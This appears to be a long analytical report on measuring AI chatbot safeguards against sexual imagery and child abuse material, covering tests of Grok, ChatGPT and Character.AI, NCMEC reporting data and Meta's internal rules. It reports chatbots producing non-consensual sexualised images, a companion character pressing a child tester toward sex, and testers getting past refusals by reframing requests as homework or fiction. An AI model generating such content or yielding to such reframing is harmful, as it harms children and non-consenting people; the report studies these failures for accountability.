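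That calculation suggests that the safeguards failed often, but it can't show which layer was at fault, because a published image got past every check. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests had been enough, whereas xAI told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had deliberately got around its safeguards. Each account may be true of some users, but a count of images doesn't show how many users fit each one.

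The counts also leave out nearly everything made in private. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, sometimes involving people who may have been minors. Outsiders can open a private Grok conversation only if the user has shared a link to it, so these 2,000 may be very different from the rest. The number of sexualised images made on Grok's app and website is unknown, and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable way to estimate it.

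## Outside tests of live chatbots

Journalists and campaigners can measure how often a chatbot refuses by sending it requests themselves, and can compare it with other companies' products by sending them the same requests.

### Reporters' requests to Grok

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February, reports the fullest test of Grok after the January restrictions. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the detailed figures. Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and told it that these were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented. The reporters had presumably all actually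 consented, so the test was much like one xAI could have run with volunteers before release.

| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27 to 28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

Reuters could not determine why the second rate was lower. If nothing had changed at xAI, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten, so the second batch is weak evidence of improvement. Both rates are still far above the rate at which safeguards ordinarily fail. A product that let through 125 of every 10,000 forbidden requests would, on average, produce fewer than one image in the first batch.

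The first batch began on the day X announced its block on revealing edits, so some of the new measures may not have been working yet. That is much less likely for the second batch. xAI also had some warning, because Reuters ran the second batch five days after first asking for comment.

X promised only narrow limits, which may explain part of the result. It had blocked such edits everywhere on the public @Grok account, but elsewhere on X only where the images were illegal. The Independent notes that the public account was no longer producing as many sexualised images, so the reporters probably succeeded mostly through private use. Even so, a reporter in London obtained sexualised pictures of a male colleague, and a lawyer told Reuters that people in Britain can be prosecuted for creating such images without consent.

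A photograph doesn't show whether the person in it agreed, but the reporters had told Grok that the person had not. In 31 of the first 45 successful requests, they had also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. These figures don't show whether the warnings had any effect, because Reuters did not publish how many requests with such warnings failed. A real abuser would have little reason to give these warnings, so in one respect the test was easier for the safeguards than real misuse.

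It is unclear how many of the 24 unsuccessful requests were stopped by safeguards. Grok called only seven of them inappropriate. In other cases it did not respond, returned a generic error or produced pictures of different, apparently AI-generated people. Replacing the person could be a deliberate safeguard or a bad edit. If only the seven explicit refusals came from safeguards, they stopped about 7% of the 98 requests.

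If the 55 requests had been independent, the margin of error on the first result would be about ten percentage points either way. The actual uncertainty is larger, because reporters sometimes made several requests in one conversation, and a model that has complied once may be more likely to comply again. The reporters also did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so we can infer little from their success rate about requests for such material.

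xAI did not answer detailed questions. It repeatedly sent the same reply: "Legacy Media Lies."

### The website, the app and the June review

AI Forensics looked at what real users had made instead of sending its own requests, so it did not measure a success rate. Its researchers, working with the magazine WIRED, found that Grok's website and app could produce images far more explicit than those Grok produced on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. In material from 19 January, they found images of possible minors, which they reported to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation that flags illegal content under EU law.

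The next day, however, Grok refused a Euronews journalist's request for a sexual image and replied that xAI had blocked images of real people in revealing clothing, according to Desmarais (2026) in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. One refusal is very weak evidence that the safeguards work. Even if Grok complied with three-quarters of such requests, as it did for the Reuters reporters, a single request would still be refused one time in four. Grok's description of its own safeguards is weak evidence too, because a chatbot can repeat a company's announcement whether or not the filters work.

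The fixes may also have protected some people better than others. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes measures that stopped obvious requests but not less direct ones. If xAI built its new filter mainly from complaints about pictures of women, the filter could have missed requests about men. Six of the nine reporters in Reuters' test were men, but without separate results for men and women, the test can't show whether men were less protected.

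By June, the clearest evidence came from Grok's website. WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links there and found dozens of sexualised images and videos of real women, including a member of the US Congress, according to IBTimes UK. The site hid their creation dates, so some could predate the restrictions. Others had appeared on X only days earlier, which suggests recent use but doesn't prove when they were generated.

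xAI and X did not answer questions about the material, but it disappeared soon afterwards. In April, after a similar report by NBC, X's safety team had stated that it prohibited users from making non-consensual explicit deepfakes and from undressing real people with its tools. Researchers told WIRED that filters added since January did seem to have reduced undressing. Some of the June material placed celebrities in newly generated sexual scenes, which a filter built to detect the removal of clothes could easily miss.

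### When rivals refuse the same request

Reuters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined to produce images and usually warned about consent. OpenAI told Reuters that it had safeguards and monitored use closely, and Meta said its tools would not comply with such requests. Google's parent company did not reply.

According to IBTimes UK, a second comparison in the June review found that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked the requests WIRED gave them, while Gemini refused one and produced an image of a celebrity for another. Google declined to comment.

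Refusals by several competitors suggest that xAI could have made Grok refuse the same request, but only if those competitors' chatbots can produce the requested picture. Claude makes no photorealistic images, so its refusal doesn't show that a developer can offer a realistic image tool and keep it safe. ChatGPT is a better comparison because it edits uploaded photographs.

The Independent does not give the number of requests sent to each rival, but the gap between Grok and the rivals is too wide for that to matter much. A chatbot that complied as often as Grok would refuse ten independent requests in a row less than once in a million tests. A chatbot that complied with 5% of requests would refuse all ten about 60% of the time. The result is good evidence that the rivals were much safer than Grok on these requests, but it does not show that they hardly ever fail.

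xAI could object that Grok's filters have a harder task. Musk has stated that Grok is supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, so the filters have to distinguish imaginary people from real ones. A tool that refuses all nudity can skip that step. But Reuters made the distinction easy by uploading photographs and describing the people in them as real and unwilling. A developer can permit nude fictional characters and still block all sexualised edits of uploaded photographs. The objection is stronger when a user describes a famous person in words, because the filter may then have to recognise a likeness in the finished image.

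A difference in users explains even less. Grok's permissive reputation may attract more people who want sexual images and so increase the number of forbidden requests, but that would not explain why Grok granted a request that ChatGPT refused when the same reporter sent it to both.

Differences in users could still make the rivals look safer than they are. People who want sexual images have spent months looking for weaknesses in Grok, and may have tried less hard elsewhere. The reporters also seem to have written their requests for Grok first. Requests developed on one product tend to expose that product's weaknesses, and may miss different ones in its rivals. This matters less for Reuters' open requests than for carefully disguised ones.

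The comparisons also do not show how often the rivals refuse harmless requests. Neither included harmless edits, such as changing the swimwear in one's own holiday photograph. A chatbot that refused to edit any picture of a person would have done perfectly in the Reuters test.

Good results on one kind of request don't carry over to another, either. Meta's Llama refused to sexualise the reporters' photographs, but an unreleased Meta chatbot had failed about two-thirds of the company's internal tests on child sexual exploitation. The Reuters comparison does suggest that developers already know how to make a chatbot decline, at least when a user openly asks for a sexualised picture of someone who has refused consent. A lack of suitable methods therefore probably doesn't explain why Grok failed on those requests.

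### Sexual conversations on teenagers' accounts

A chatbot that writes sexual stories for adults needs to know each user's correct age to keep those stories from children. In April 2025, ChatGPT failed to do this even on accounts registered to minors. TechCrunch (2025) created such accounts, including one for a fictional 13-year-old, and began a new chat on each with an openly sexual request. After a few more messages, ChatGPT usually offered sexual stories, and it often asked which themes the user wanted.

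The behaviour OpenAI treated as a fault was a systematic failure, because it appeared on account after account, within a few messages and in answer to a direct request. A small test before release would very probably have found it. OpenAI's policy required users aged 13 to 18 to have a parent's consent, but TechCrunch found that OpenAI did not check for it when a child signed up.

ChatGPT did much better in 2026. In August, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, classifiers and settings that it turns on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The company's rules for these accounts forbid first-person sexual role-play, even when it is not explicit. In October, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, published *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment covering more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused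 every request for romantic or sexual role-play in both periods.

The institute nevertheless gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", mainly because of how it handled mental-health crises. Those failures aren't evidence of how it handles sexual content. The clean result on role-play is also limited evidence, since most of the 4,000 prompts were about other subjects and the assessment doesn't give the number that asked for sexual role-play. If 100 did, and ChatGPT refused them all, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. The institute did not test image generation.

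ChatGPT was less consistent when the romance was only implied. It turned down direct declarations of love, but when testers asked everyday questions that assumed a relationship, it answered as their partner. These answers were not sexual, but they suggest that the safeguard relied on recognisable romantic statements and could miss the same situation when it was expressed in ordinary words.

In violent role-play, ChatGPT sometimes said it would not take part and then continued the scene in the next sentence. A tester who recorded only the opening refusal would have counted such an answer as safe. For the same reason, anyone measuring sexual role-play has to read the whole answer.

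OpenAI objected that most of the testing might have finished before parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). This is a serious objection to the results on parental alerts, because OpenAI says alerts can't work until a parent's and a teenager's accounts have been linked for about three hours. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer. The dispute matters little for the role-play results, since ChatGPT refused those requests whether or not a parent's account was linked.

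Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it assesses. That could make it lenient, but it gave ChatGPT the worst rating on its scale.

### A 41% failure rate that includes no sexual requests

*OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises a second test from that autumn. The Center for Countering Digital Harm ran it, the nonprofit that had earlier counted Grok's images under the name Center for Countering Digital Hate. Brinsa (2026), in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, explains that all the questions concerned eating disorders, substance abuse, or suicide and self-harm, so the study provides no failure rate for sexual content.

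The study's method still helps explain how such tests work. In October, the researchers set up four ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds, one each in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada, and linked each to a parent's account. They asked the same 30 questions from every account, starting a new conversation for each question, and judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful.

The researchers then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the 71 questions that had received a safe answer, often presenting the request as homework, research or fiction. ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 49 of them, which raised its failure rate from 41% at the first attempt to 82% (98 of 120) by the time the researchers stopped trying. A report that gives only one of these rates, without saying how long the testers persisted, is hard to compare with any other.

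The 120 answers are also less informative than answers to 120 different questions would have been. With 120 independent questions, the margin of error on the 41% would be about nine percentage points. If all four accounts tended to get the same answer to a question, the study would effectively have only 30 questions and a margin of about 18 points.

During the second round, OpenAI paused the Irish account, and the researchers counted its unfinished attempts as safe. A company can therefore interrupt a persistent user of a live product in a way that isn't possible when a model is tested in a laboratory, although this happened on only one of the four accounts. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and argued that researchers don't apply this method consistently to different AI products. That is a good reason not to rank ChatGPT against its rivals on this evidence, but ChatGPT still gave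 harmful answers.

### A character that ignored the child's age

Companion services pose a different problem because their users talk with invented characters that are supposed to stay in role. In 2025, the child-safety groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative tested Character.AI, one of the best-known services, with accounts registered to children. According to Brinsa, a character presented as a 21-year-old man kept pursuing a sexual encounter after a researcher posing as a 12-year-old told it that age.

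After the service filtered out one of the character's messages, the character pressed the supposed child to continue in a private chat. Blocking the message did not end the conversation or change the character's goal. A developer that measured only the share of forbidden messages it blocked would count this as a success.

The account and the conversation both identified the user as a child, but the service did not use that information to stop the role-play. Having a user's correct age is therefore not enough. One conversation can't show how often this happened, and a companion service differs from a general chatbot in its features and users. Character.AI later barred under-18s from open-ended chats.

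### When the account has the wrong age

Bans on minors and special modes for teenagers work only for children whom the company recognises as children. To test what happens to the others, the Youth AI Safety Institute registered several ChatGPT accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, and its testers then behaved like young teenagers for seven days. They sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 chats, on subjects such as puberty, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission. They also said outright that they were 13.

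ChatGPT acknowledged this and sometimes repeated the correct age in its answers, but it never moved the accounts into the teenage version or asked for proof of age. The model writing the answers had been given the user's age, but a separate system decides which protections an account receives. According to the institute, that system uses how old the account is, when and how the person uses it, what they talk about and what age they give. Seven days on new accounts may have been too short for it to reach a conclusion, but until it did, a child would go without the teenage protections.

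The testers found that the extra protection failed to turn on for these accounts. They did not report using the accounts to ask for sexual role-play, so their result does not show that ChatGPT wrote sexual stories for someone who claimed to be 13.

A simple calculation shows why such errors matter. Let u be the share of minors whom the system treats as adults, k the share of sexual requests that the adult version grants, and m the share that the teenage version wrongly grants. If minors in both groups make equally many requests, the share of their requests that succeed is

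u × k + (1 − u) × m

Suppose that 20% of minors register as adults and the age predictor finds half of them, so that u is 10%. If the adult version grants 90% of sexual requests and the teenage version wrongly grants 1%, then

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 9.9%

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how little better refusals help when the chatbot has a child's age wrong. Making the teenage version perfect would reduce the total only from 9.9% to 9%. If the predictor found none of the children registered as adults, as in the institute's test, the total would be 18.8%.

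If the adult version also refused all but 1% of sexual requests, only 1% of minors' requests would succeed, no matter how many users' ages the system got wrong. A developer that lets its chatbot write erotica for adults therefore relies on its age checks to protect children.

OpenAI can make its age checks stricter, but that will put more adults in the teenage version. They can leave by verifying their age with an outside company, which some may be unwilling to do. Age checks can affect a very large number of people. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that Meta blocked more than 750,000 accounts in Australia as belonging to under-16s. If 2% of those decisions were wrong, 15,000 people would have lost their accounts by mistake.

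## What monitoring and abuse reports show

A developer can examine far more of a chatbot's use than any outside tester can, including private conversations, so its records should be the best evidence of how often people try to make forbidden material and how often they succeed. But the public sees only a few totals from those records, and most of them don't count the chatbot's failures.

### From a flag to the police

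Monitoring usually starts with software, either hash matching or a classifier. Anthropic, for example, checks images users send to Claude against NCMEC's list of known abuse images, according to its *CSAM Detection and Reporting*. At OpenAI, a trained reviewer may examine material that a classifier flags. If the company concludes that the material is CSAM, it bans the account and files a report with NCMEC's CyberTipline.

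If the abuse seems to be continuing, OpenAI investigates further and sends NCMEC a supplemental report. When the user came through another company's app, OpenAI notifies that company and gives it a chance to ban the person. If the problem persists, OpenAI cuts off the app. Anthropic also uses milder measures, such as warnings and account restrictions, and may close accounts in severe or repeated cases.

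NCMEC then tries to work out where the offence happened and which police force should receive the report. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* distinguishes referrals, which contain enough information for police to act on, from informational reports, which contain too little or concern images that many people have already reported. In 2025, NCMEC classed more than 4.5 million reports as informational and flagged about 53,000 as urgent. About 77% of the year's reports concerned uploads by users outside the United States, so the police who have to follow up are usually in another country.

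An account name doesn't identify a person, so investigators often need more records from the chatbot company or the user's internet provider. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026 and 794 government requests for user data, for crimes of every kind. Even if every request had followed from a different report, police would have asked OpenAI for more data on fewer than 1% of the reports. They may still have investigated the others, since a report may already contain what they need, one request can cover several accounts, and an investigation can take longer than six months.

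### A duty to report but not to search

A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, requires US companies to report suspected CSAM once they become aware of it. Since 2024 it has also required them to report the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. But under subsection (f), companies do not have to monitor their users or search for such material. Using NCMEC's list of known images is also voluntary. At the end of 2025, only 78 of the more than 2,000 companies registered to make reports used it.

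How much a company has to report therefore depends partly on whether it searches, and one that doesn't may have nothing to report. Just over 300 companies filed any reports in 2025, and five of them filed more than three-quarters of the total.

The Fourth Amendment gives Congress a reason to leave the search voluntary. It limits searches by the government, and if Congress forced companies to search, courts might treat them as government agents and throw out the evidence. Voluntary scanning can also lead to disputes over warrants. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that police had needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had looked at. Other appeals courts have been more lenient, but if a developer has a person check each image before reporting it, the police may not need a warrant to open it.

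### What the developers' totals count

OpenAI filed 69% more reports in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, when it filed 75,027. OpenAI says it may file several reports about one user or image and that its total includes supplemental reports, so these figures don't measure the number of offenders. The difference can be large. Amazon says its photo-storage service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025, or about seven per account.

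Anthropic's numbers rose much faster. It reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and filed 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. The units differ, since one report can contain several files, but that can't explain most of a rise that large.

Of the 15,079 reports, 2,018 came from a classifier for new material and 12,614 from hash matching, which means a user had uploaded an abuse image that was already on a list. Claude did not make those images, so these reports are not evidence that its safeguards failed, and in many cases a safeguard probably worked. OpenAI has also seen users upload abuse images and ask ChatGPT to describe them in detail or include them in a sexual role-play. OpenAI's total combines such uploads with requests for new material, so it does not show how often ChatGPT produced anything forbidden.

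The number of reports depends on two things that the public can't observe separately:

reports = abusive incidents × share detected and reported

OpenAI's 69% increase could mean 69% more abuse, more users, or the same amount of abuse with detection improving from 50% to about 84%. Anthropic's increase can't be mainly due to its classifier for new material, because the total would have risen to about 13,000 without it. The rest could be due to more people uploading known images or to wider or better matching.

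Account bans are an even poorer measure. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, 1.45 million in the second half and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. These totals cover every kind of violation. Anthropic has also expanded its listed grounds for bans, from breaches of its usage policy to include breaches of its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves.

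### The 1.5 million reports involving generative AI

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page lists 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 increase came from Amazon's scan of its training data, which produced about 1.1 million reports, and not from AI-generated abuse images. None of Amazon's reports concerned a chatbot user, and nearly all were false positives that Amazon later withdrew, so almost three-quarters of the 1.5 million reports were mistakes.

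People misunderstood the total for months. According to the Stanford CIS post, an early press report gave Amazon's figure, then 380,000, without explaining what it measured, and NCMEC wrote of an "alarming increase" without explaining it either. The post's own explanation was that every report concerned a known abuse image, but Amazon's review contradicted this.

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) divides up the reports from 2025:

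| What the report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| A user putting an abuse file into an AI tool without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
| Some link to generative AI, but too little information to say what | More than 133,000 |
| A user trying to generate CSAM with an uploaded image and a text prompt | More than 30,000 |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
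| A user generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based grooming | 3,000 |

Without Amazon's reports, the total is about 400,000, still six times the figure for 2024. NCMEC says more than 182,000 reports involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made CSAM. But that figure matches the sum of three rows in the table, and four-fifths of it comes from the row with no text prompts. One of NCMEC's pages says these users altered or manipulated the files, and the other says they used AI "to engage or alter" them. Without a prompt, it is hard to know what a user wanted the tool to do, and some of these reports may involve only the upload of a known image.

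The 30,000 attempts and the 7,000 cases of generation or possession come closest to measuring misuse of image tools. These figures don't distinguish general chatbots from specialised "nudify" apps, and some attempts may have failed. The 7,000 also looks low for a year across the industry, given that the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok's account alone published about 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days. The comparison is rough, because one report can contain many images and the Grok estimate included children in swimwear.

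Companies also seem to be bad at recognising AI-generated images and videos in what they report. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 of the reported files as AI-generated, while the companies had marked just over 11,000, even though the reporting form has had a box for this since October 2023.

### OpenAI's tools of November 2026

OpenAI released a classifier on 16 November 2026 that addresses part of this problem. According to Newsroom America, it estimates whether an image is CSAM and separately indicates whether the image may be AI-generated, which OpenAI describes as a first for a widely available tool.

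OpenAI evaluated the new tool on images that users had uploaded. It produced 48% fewer flags than the old tool while finding about as many abusive images, so each flag was roughly twice as likely to be correct. For example, if 100 of every 1,000 flags from the old tool were correct, the new tool would find the same 100 images with 520 flags. The share of correct flags would rise from 10% to 19%, and reviewers would have 480 fewer flags to check.

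Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of flags, while invideo AI reported that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures don't conflict, because fal counted only the flags that the classifier was surest about, and a company may have reasons not to ban someone whose picture it has flagged. Still, they suggest that a company can't assume a classifier will be as accurate on its own traffic as it was on another company's.

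ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children. Judging age can't be the only difficulty, since a toddler is much easier to tell from an adult than a 17-year-old is. OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video.

The tool is free, but organisations have to apply, and OpenAI approves only those that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST, a nonprofit, offers free software called Coop for both tasks, and OpenAI connected its classifier to Coop at launch. ROOST therefore has an interest in the tool's success. So does Camille François, who works with ROOST and co-wrote the favourable review by Rodriguez and colleagues. Both pieces nevertheless publicise the classifier's weaknesses, and ROOST has begun a study comparing the accuracy of CSAM detection tools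 in general.

When OpenAI warns a ChatGPT user and pauses the account, it removes the offending conversation, but the user can still reach specialist support. OpenAI took advice from abuse-prevention organisations and from two academics, who independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. Offering help makes sense for someone who has not yet offended and might stop.

The change will also make future statistics harder to interpret. OpenAI had promised to report every request for CSAM, but now repeated attempts only "may" lead to a report. If OpenAI now warns some users it would once have reported, the number of reports could fall even if abuse does not. A drop in repeated attempts would also be ambiguous, because warned users may have stopped or moved to another service.

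### Why monitoring misses abuse or comes too late

A banned user can easily move to another service, because a ban applies only to one company's product. No company monitors someone who runs an open-weight image model on a home computer. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme in which companies share warning signs about accounts involved in child exploitation, but this can help only when an offender uses more than one participating service.

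There are far too many cases for people to check one by one. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in six months average about 63,000 a day. If each reviewer made 500 decisions a day, Anthropic would need 126 reviewers working every day to check every ban, so software presumably makes most of these decisions. Users appealed 398,000 times in the same period, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every ten appeals. The error rate across all bans could be much lower, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, or higher, because many people who lose an account unfairly never appeal.

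Victims and journalists could complain about Grok's public posts even if no classifier had flagged them, but they never see private chats. Members of the public made about 170,000 of the CyberTipline's 21.3 million reports in 2025, less than 1%, so reporting depends almost entirely on what companies detect. Monitoring also varies with how people access a model. For example, Anthropic relies partly on its partners to monitor Claude on their platforms.

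Deleting data protects users' privacy, but it also limits what investigators can find later. Suppose a company deletes conversations after 30 days and learns in March of a kind of abuse that began in January. It can no longer search January's conversations to find out who was involved or how many images the product made. US law requires companies to keep reported material for a year, but that doesn't cover conversations that nobody flagged.

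Even abuse that a company detects and reports may not be investigated. More than 10% of industry reports in 2025 had too little information for NCMEC to tell where the offence took place, so it couldn't send them to a local police force, though federal investigators could still see them. NCMEC named 12 companies with this problem in more than half their reports, including xAI, Amazon's AI division and Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI. It noted considerable improvement at xAI and Amazon in early 2026. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* calls for more effective reporting pipelines, which would help, but better reports can't make up for a shortage of detectives.

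### The dispute over wider scanning

One response to missed abuse is to scan more services, more kinds of content, and conversations that no classifier has flagged. Opponents object that this treats everyone as a suspect to find a few offenders. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and abuse they have suffered, and many would say less if they thought an employee might read it. A filter could also flag someone who is frightened by their own thoughts and looking for help.

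They also object that mistakes are inevitable at this scale, as nearly 500 researchers warned when they opposed European plans to scan private messages. Amazon's million false positives support this objection. Those reports concerned pictures from the public web, so no user came under suspicion, but the same error rate on private uploads would have led to many false accusations. And once a company has built a system to search conversations for one kind of illegal content, a government could pressure it to search for others.

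Child-safety organisations reply that the children in the images have a right to privacy too. One child's abuse images have been in circulation for 20 years, and NCMEC has seen them in reports more than 1.4 million times. Matching images against NCMEC's list is narrow, because analysts check each image at least three times before adding it and the software does not need to analyse anything else a user has sent. Detection can also lead police to a child in danger. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM, and in many cases the offender knew the child and had direct access to them.

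The privacy objection is weaker for chatbots than for encrypted messages. Scanning an encrypted message exposes something that only the sender and recipient were supposed to see, whereas a chatbot company's computers have to process every request in order to answer it. An automatic check that blocks a forbidden picture and keeps no record adds little intrusion on the user's privacy. Serious harm, including harm from false alarms, begins when the company stores the conversation, shows it to a reviewer or sends it to the police.

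That favours checking all uploads against lists of known images and blocking suspicious requests automatically. Having staff read unflagged conversations is harder to justify, except in a small random sample with names removed, which would intrude on far fewer people. Supporters of wider scanning also need to show what it adds. In six months, Anthropic's classifier for new material led to 2,018 reports that hash matching alone would not have produced. This is a substantial gain, but its value depends on how many innocent pictures the classifier also flagged.

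### Abuse that nobody detected

As ROOST points out, hotline figures reflect how much abuse companies detect and report, not how much there is. A developer with 1,000 reports may have stopped nearly all the abuse on its service or found a tenth of it, and one with no reports may have a safe product or no detection. Even the developer may not know the true number, as xAI did not for its app and website. The value of Amazon's statement that it is "not aware of any instances" of its models generating CSAM depends on how thoroughly the company looked.

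A developer with two detectors can at least estimate what both have missed. If they make their errors independently, the total number of abusive images is about

images found by the first × images found by the second ÷ images found by both

Suppose two detectors each find 800 images, 640 of them in common. The estimated total is 800 × 800 ÷ 640 = 1,000. Together the detectors found 960, so neither found the remaining 40 or so. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

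For abuse images, the estimate will usually be too low, because detectors trained on similar data tend to miss the same images. If the two detectors had 760 images in common, the formula would give a total of about 842, with only 2 missed. Both detectors could be excellent, or both could recognise the same familiar kinds of abuse and miss everything else. The method also works poorly for adults' intimate images, because detectors can't determine from an image whether the person in it consented.

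## What internal documents and staff accounts reveal

Internal documents and former employees' accounts from Meta, xAI and OpenAI provide some evidence of three reasons a product may break its company's public ban. Sometimes the rules that staff work from are looser than the published ones. Sometimes the company employs too few people to carry out a sound rule. A company can also add a permissive feature, after which every filter has to make finer distinctions than before.

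### How the evidence comes out

Outsiders see only a small, unrepresentative part of these companies' internal documents. During discovery, each side in a lawsuit must give the other relevant documents, but the defendant can dispute which ones are relevant, and the plaintiff then quotes those that help its case. New Mexico's attorney general complained that Meta had refused to produce all its records on chatbots, and Meta's lawyers replied that these had no bearing on the case, according to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*. Both sides therefore influenced which chatbot documents became public, and we shouldn't expect their opposing biases to cancel out.

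Leaks have a different bias, because employees who objected to a decision have more reason to talk to a reporter than those who agreed with it. Written warnings also exist only at companies that employ people to give them, so a company without a child-safety department might have a worse product but no such warnings on record. Police searches are a third way to obtain documents. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) describes how French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026. X would not have chosen which documents they took, if any.

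The public documents came out selectively, through lawsuits and leaks, so nobody can use them to estimate how often Meta's executives overruled their safety staff, or to compare Meta with a company that hasn't been sued. But selection doesn't change what a document says, so once a company confirms that a leaked rulebook is genuine, the leaker's motive doesn't matter much.

### Meta's chatbot rulebook

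In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Meta confirmed was authentic (Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). The document defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to praise a child's looks, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

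The standards described the answers that were acceptable, not those that were ideal. A model or classifier trained on the contractors' labels will tend to allow whatever they marked as acceptable, so such safeguards can work as their designers intended and still allow content that the public rule forbids.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit both content that sexualises children and sexualised role-play between adults and minors. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, but declined to share the new version. Stone acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

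The explanation that this was a mistake is hard to accept in full. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had its chief ethicist. Some of them may have approved the 200 pages without noticing the passages. But a contractor who followed the standards exactly would have passed the romantic conversations, so this particular problem was not one of inconsistent enforcement.

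Meta's staff had also paid attention to sexual content in general, and the same document dealt carefully with sexual pictures of famous adults. A chatbot was to reject a request for a naked picture of the singer Taylor Swift, and it could answer a request for a topless one with a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

### Who decided on romantic companions

Meta released chatbots designed as companions in early 2024. Two years later, New Mexico's attorney general filed internal messages from that period in court. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, a Reuters report from January 2026, describes the main ones:

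| Date | Writer | Content |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy | A product that lets adults create romantic characters under 18 is not "advisable or defensible" |
| In reply | Antigone Davis, global safety head | Safety staff should push to block such characters, because they sexualise minors |
| February 2024 | An employee whose name the court papers conceal | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wants no explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, and no adult romance with under-18 characters |
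| 20 February 2024 | Summary of a meeting | Zuckerberg wants rules "less restrictive than proposed" and "racier" conversation for adults |
| March 2024 | Two employees | Zuckerberg has rejected parental controls, and staff are working on romantic chatbots that under-18s may use |
| Not given | Nick Clegg, then head of global policy | Sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions, and a backlash is inevitable |

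The messages are genuine, but they are second-hand evidence about Zuckerberg, and the filing cites nothing he wrote. One employee reported that managers of the AI group had refused parental controls, "stating Mark decision", so the claim had passed through at least two people. New Mexico alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations.

Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking" and said that even the selected documents show Zuckerberg ordering that explicit chatbots be kept from younger users, which is a fair reading of the February message. Together, the messages are consistent with Zuckerberg having opposed explicit talk with younger teenagers, accepted romance with teenagers, and refused to give parents an off switch.

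That position is hard to build into a product. A filter would have to separate romance from sex in conversations that can drift from one to the other over many turns, and trained refusals tend to weaken in such long conversations. The *Wall Street Journal* found in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots took part in sexual role-play with users of all ages and that some played sexualised underage characters. The product therefore broke even the limits Meta credits to Zuckerberg. In January 2026, days before the messages became public, Meta announced it had withdrawn the companions from teenagers until it had a new version.

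### What the New Mexico court decided

The March 2026 verdict against Meta settled less about the chatbots than the size of the penalty suggests. The jury applied the state's consumer-protection law and agreed that the company had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience (Fortune, 2026). Jurors counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million.

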